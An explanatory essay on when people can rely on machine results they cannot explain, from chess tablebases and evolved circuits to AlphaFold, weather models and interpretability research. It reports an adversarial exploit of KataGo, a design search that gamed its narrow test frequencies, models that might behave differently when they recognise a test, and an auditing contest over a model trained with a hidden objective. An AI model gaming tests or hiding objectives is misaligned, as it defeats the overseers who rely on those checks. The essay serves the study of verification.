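Chess players, like mathematicians, have answers that they can trust completely but cannot explain. An endgame tablebase is a database that lists every legal position with a given set of pieces and the result of perfect play from each. A program builds it backwards. It starts from the positions where Black is in checkmate, finds those where White can give mate at once, then those where every Black move allows that, and so on. If *d* is the number of moves until mate, counting each side's moves separately, then

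*d* = 1 + the smallest *d* that White can reach, when White is to move,

*d* = 1 + the largest *d* that Black can reach, when Black is to move and every move loses.

If Black has two legal moves and White can give mate immediately after either, both resulting positions have *d* = 1, so Black's position has *d* = 2. Positions that never get a number, for either side, are draws. A second program can check each entry against its neighbours, so people don't have to trust the first program.

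Chess tablebases overturned some expert verdicts. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling described a defensive set-up that was supposed to let a knight hold out against two bishops. In the 1980s Ken Thompson's tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, but may need 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so in practice the defender could draw some of these lost positions.

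FIDE, the international chess federation, responded in the late 1980s by allowing 75 moves in six endings, including this one. But researchers kept finding longer wins, and in 1992 FIDE went back to fifty moves for all endings. The rule could not be set from the databases alone, because it exists to stop people from playing on forever. Correspondence players, who have days to think, can now claim a win from a seven-piece tablebase regardless of how many moves it would take.

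The longest win in chess with seven pieces or fewer takes 549 moves. The eight-piece tablebase is unfinished, but in 2021 a search found a position where the winning side needs 584 moves just to reach a simpler ending. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that playing through an earlier long win was like being told the meaning of life in Estonian.

People have learned from some of the databases. In 1977 the grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against a database's rook and failed to win within fifty moves. He studied the ending, tried again from another position and captured the rook on his fiftieth move. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote three books of advice based on his analysis of tablebases.

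Extracting rules automatically was harder. Around 1980 Ross Quinlan wrote a program that compressed part of a database into a decision tree, a flow chart of simple questions about the position. The tree gave correct answers, but chess experts could not follow it. Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett got more readable rules by having a person divide the problem into named parts before the program learned a rule for each. Human concepts therefore helped people understand results that had been established without them. Nobody has produced a comparable guide to the 549-move win.

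### Go after AlphaGo

Go gives much broader evidence of learning than the study of four chess grandmasters. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any professional, to estimate each side's chances, and scored a move as

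100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move),

with both chances as percentages. If KataGo's choice gives a 55 per cent chance and the player's gives 52, the player scores 97.

Scores for the quality of Go players' moves had changed comparatively little in 66 years, but rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs appeared in 2017. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it makes the game's sequence different from every earlier game in their data. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11. Novel moves had previously been 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones, so the gap nearly closed, but they were still no better on average.

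To test whether players had simply memorised the programs' choices, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's. The remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Players' replies improved too when their opponents had just departed from the program's preferred line.

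This makes it unlikely that players only memorised whole games, but they could still have memorised parts of them. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner, and a familiar corner can appear on an otherwise new board. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice. The study shows that professionals now play moves that a stronger player rates more highly, but it doesn't show how well they understand why those moves are good.

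The Go programs had a weakness that never showed in their victories over professionals. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games. It let KataGo surround some of its stones with a large ring, then captured the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and in 2023, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program. Almost any human opponent would have noticed the danger. Ordinary games were a good test of how the programs play ordinary Go, but researchers found this weakness only by searching for failures.

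### The circuit that worked on one chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported a circuit that no engineer would have designed. He used a chip that software can rewire, and wanted a grid of 100 cells in one corner to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. A clock to time the signals would have made this easy, but he did not provide one. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals repeat.

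*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Thompson used a program to find the design by artificial evolution. The program began with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that control the cells. It loaded each setting onto the chip and scored it by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. In each generation, it kept the best setting unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining good settings and flipping a few bits. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The final circuit switched cleanly between 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other.

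Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He held cells at constant values, keeping each change that did not impair the circuit, until only the cells that mattered could still vary. Some of these had no connection by which they could affect the output. He suspected that they influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit relied on the cells' physical behaviour rather than their intended function as logic gates.

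The popular article quoted in sowbug's blog post *On the Origin of Circuits* (2012) says that disabling any one of five cells stopped the chip from telling the tones apart. Thompson's own account is less dramatic, since holding one of the cells in the top-left corner constant had only a small effect. More seriously, the article also reports that the same settings did not work reliably on other chips of the same type.

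A manufacturer who had relied on Thompson's tests would have sold faulty products. About 250,000 trials on one chip are very weak evidence about other chips, because a circuit can exploit any quirk that stays the same across the trials. Tests on ten chips would have exposed the fault without any understanding of the circuit. But understanding helps people choose such tests, since an engineer who knew that the circuit depended on stray coupling would want to try another chip. Thompson later made his circuits more robust by evolving them on several chips at different temperatures.

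Engineers need not reject every design that breaks their usual rules. Those rules would have prevented the fault in Thompson's circuit, but they would also have ruled out its unusually compact design. If engineers know enough about how a strange circuit might fail, they can sometimes use it safely by adding a simple circuit that detects a failure and resets the strange one.

### An antenna and radio chips

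NASA's three Space Technology 5 satellites, launched in March 2006, carried small evolved antennas that looked like bent paper clips. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and their colleagues had a program vary the lengths and angles of the wires, simulate how each antenna would transmit, and keep the best. When mission planners changed the satellites' orbit, the mission needed a different radiation pattern, and the team evolved a new antenna in about a month.

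The engineers could not give a simple reason for each bend in the antenna, but they built prototypes and measured their radiation pattern before the launch. Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, also determine what any arrangement of wires will do. The engineers could therefore calculate how a slightly different bend would affect the signal, whereas Thompson had no such calculation for his circuit.

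Radio-frequency chip design is a recent example of the same approach. In December 2024 Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and his colleagues published a way to design the metal structures that guide signals in wireless chips. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions, but Sengupta's team divided the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, too many to simulate. A neural network learned to estimate what a pattern would do, which reduced the search to minutes.

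The resulting patterns look random, and Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them. His team could still check them with full simulations, and then by manufacturing and measuring the chips. He also warned that the method sometimes produces designs that don't work, which human engineers have to catch. This is easy to manage when a bad design only wastes a prototype. Engineers know the physics of these chips but have few general principles they could apply from one pattern to the next.

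### Gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational wave slightly stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. The LIGO observatory detects these waves by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to look for better detector layouts (*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025).

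Moving a mirror from one beam to another is an all-or-nothing change, which makes designs hard to improve gradually. Krenn and colleagues therefore gave Urania a large grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable numbers. Setting a mirror to let nearly all the light through effectively removes it, so small numerical changes can turn one layout into another. The program ran about a thousand searches in parallel and simplified promising designs by deleting parts that made no difference.

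For a fair comparison, the researchers also tuned the more than 50 adjustable numbers in Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors. Urania still found more than 50 better designs. These were its largest gains in sensitivity over the tuned Voyager:

| Signals | Frequencies (cycles a second) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times |
| The earliest black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 times |
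| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron-star collisions | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times |

These are peak gains, and the average gains are smaller. A detector with *r* times the range surveys *r*³ times the volume of space, so even a modest gain can greatly increase the number of detections. An average gain of 4.1 for neutron-star collisions would mean almost 70 times as many detections.

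In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari said the AI's early designs looked like "alien things" with no symmetry or beauty. His team took months to understand one of them. It sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before detection, probably to use a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. The physicists could make sense of the unfamiliar design because they already had a theory that covered it.

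Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail. Most of the layouts they examined feed laser light into the far sides of the arms instead of splitting one beam at the corner, which allows weaker lasers. The design for detecting exploding stars uses the pressure of light on very lightweight mirrors to amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. They found the design for neutron-star collisions the least intuitive, and the simplified version they present is easier to understand but only half as sensitive as the original.

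*AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, describes many of the other tricks as "still completely alien" to the researchers. "Alien" here means only that the researchers do not yet understand the tricks.

Nobody has built any of these detectors, so all the gains come from simulation. The program also readily exploited gaps in its test. When the researchers checked sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced designs that worked very well at exactly those frequencies and nowhere else. The simplified designs also had far too much noise from heat, which the main search had left out, so the researchers required longer distances between mirrors and searched again. They noticed both problems because they knew what a real detector has to do.

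Mario Krenn's group used similar software to design a smaller experiment, which would entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, meaning that the two would share a single quantum state. The design looked so unlike the standard experiment that Krenn thought it must be wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team in Nanjing built it and confirmed that it did. Once the physicists knew where to look, they could see that the design used a technique from another part of optics.

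A machine's answer can still lack an explanation when it is written in familiar notation. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter. Any physicist can read the formula, and it fits the data better than the one people had devised, but Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that it was "lacking the story about how you get there".

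### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence.

Biologists had a good way to judge such programs long before AlphaFold existed. Since 1994 the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected sequences whose shapes experimenters have found, or are about to find, but have not published. Teams submit predictions without knowing the answers, and independent assessors score them. The main score is

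(*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈)/4,

where *P*ₖ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within *k* ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom). A prediction with 78, 92, 98 and 100 per cent within the four distances scores 92. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4, far ahead of every other entry. Its developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

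AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not the steps by which the protein reaches it, and its success has not explained how a chain of amino acids folds so quickly. Researchers do understand part of what AlphaFold relies on. It compares the protein's sequence with related ones from other organisms, because amino acids that tend to change together over evolution are probably close together in the protein. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found evidence that AlphaFold had also learned something like the physical energy that makes one shape more stable than another.

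A program can do well on natural proteins without having learned the physics. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, a later version that also predicts how proteins bind to small molecules. They took a protein that binds the molecule ATP and replaced all the amino acids lining the pocket with the smallest one, glycine. This removed most of what should hold ATP in place, but the program still put it there. CASP could not have revealed this failure, because few natural proteins have pockets altered in this way. A biologist who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding would need to know about the failure.

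AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, which helps biologists decide what to check. They mostly treat its predictions as very good hypotheses, and still do the experiment when a lot depends on an exact shape.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can check their predictions sooner than people who predict protein structures. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned model operationally alongside its older, physics-based model. The new model was trained on decades of past weather and uses far less computing power. Forecasters compare both models' forecasts with new observations every day, and the machine-learned forecasts are better on many measures.

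Most of these measures average errors over many places and days. A common one is the mean squared error, and it can reward forecasts that nobody would want. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with an equal chance of each, and none on the other. A forecast of 10 millimetres for both towns is certain to be wrong, while a forecast of 20 for one and none for the other is right half the time:

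| Forecast | Total squared error if right about the town | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in both towns | – | – | 200 |
| 20 mm in one, 0 in the other | 0 | 800 | 400 |

Early machine-learned weather models produced blurred forecasts, which scored better than sharper ones even though they described weather that would not happen. Developers have since reduced the blurring by training models to produce many possible forecasts and scoring the whole range.

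Rare disasters are a harder problem because they barely affect average scores. In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all the strong tropical cyclones from one model's training data, then tested it on the strongest ones, and it predicted much weaker storms. A model trained on the full record could similarly underestimate a storm stronger than any in the record, and years of good daily scores would not reveal this weakness.

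Scientists have begun to test what the models have learned about the atmosphere. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added artificial disturbances to one called Pangu-Weather and found that it responded much as physical theory predicts. Tobias Selz and George Craig found that the same model fails to reproduce the fast growth of very small disturbances, which in the real atmosphere limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. These tests don't explain how the network makes its forecasts, but they help forecasters judge when they can rely on it. Forecasters can also check its forecasts against those of the physics-based model.

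### A claim about an enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had identified an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports. The finding has not yet been independently tested. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short repeated pieces of DNA beside the gene for one such enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein.

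The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anyone who knows some genetics can understand the pattern, so the result is surprising but not opaque. Nobody yet knows what the system does. People did the laboratory work, and their early experiments suggest that the system might be programmable, but other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota says the results "don't demonstrate gene editing".

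Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied the same system for four years. They had not published the work, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. He asks in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) whether Claude reasoned its way to the result or learned it from his data. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication about the system. NDTV notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

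If Mestre's group did find the same repeats, as he claims, the system is more likely to be real, since two teams noticed it. But the result is then weaker evidence that Claude can make discoveries, because the finding was not new and Claude might have had help. Laboratory experiments can show what the system does, but deciding who deserves credit would require dated records from Copenhagen and the full instructions and logs from Anthropic, which had not described its exact prompts. A cleaner test of Claude's ability would use a system that some laboratory had found but never mentioned to an AI model, much as CASP uses unpublished structures.

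### When people can do without an explanation

People in these fields accepted many results without an explanation, as doctors have long done with some medicines. They did so most safely when something outside the machine's control could show that it was wrong, and when they could find out before a mistake did much damage:

| Result | What can show that it is wrong | How soon | What limits the damage |
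|---|---|---|---|
| Chess tablebase | The rules of chess | As soon as a program checks it | Only games are at stake |
| Evolved antenna | Measurements of a prototype | Before launch | Engineers can reject it |
| Protein structure | An experiment | Often months | Biologists can check before relying on it |
| Weather forecast | The weather | Days | Forecasters also have a physics-based model |
| Detector design | So far, only a simulation | Years, if anyone builds it | Physicists can test parts first |

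The test also has to cover the conditions in which people will use the result. Thompson's circuit had an independent test and almost immediate feedback, but only on one chip. Later attempts to explain a result often reveal such gaps, so they are worth continuing even after the result has passed its tests.

Interpretability researchers can get feedback much faster than biologists or meteorologists. They can change an activation, see the effect on a model's output within seconds, and repeat the experiment as often as they like. But this speed applies only to claims about what a model does now, in situations that researchers can set up. They may be unable to check whether a model will stay honest once it controls a company's accounts until the company has given it control, and test results could be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested.

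The harm a wrong explanation does depends on how people use it. A wrong account of a small network that adds numbers wastes some researchers' time. If a company relies on a wrong account to decide that a powerful model is safe to release, the harm could be large and hard to reverse. Meteorologists can check a machine-learned forecast against one based on physics, but no established theory of language models allows a similar check. The lack of a theory also makes it harder to explain results later. Adhikari's team could recognise an old idea from quantum optics in a strange design, and the researchers who studied modular addition could recognise trigonometry, but much of what a large model does may match nothing in a textbook.

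Above all, interpretability research lacks an agreed answer to compare explanations with. Experimenters can determine a protein's shape without using AlphaFold, but nobody has an independent way to find the true explanation of a large model. Researchers can only test predictions drawn from an explanation, and they usually choose those predictions themselves.

The nearest thing to CASP in interpretability research is a contest in which one team hides something in a model and others look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Three teams found it, and the fourth could not inspect the model's weights or training data. Such contests give researchers a test they cannot adjust to suit their explanations. But people choose the hidden objectives and can plant only what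 they already know how to describe, whereas the proteins in CASP come from nature. A team that does well shows that it can find familiar kinds of faults, but it might still miss a concept that the model developed for itself.
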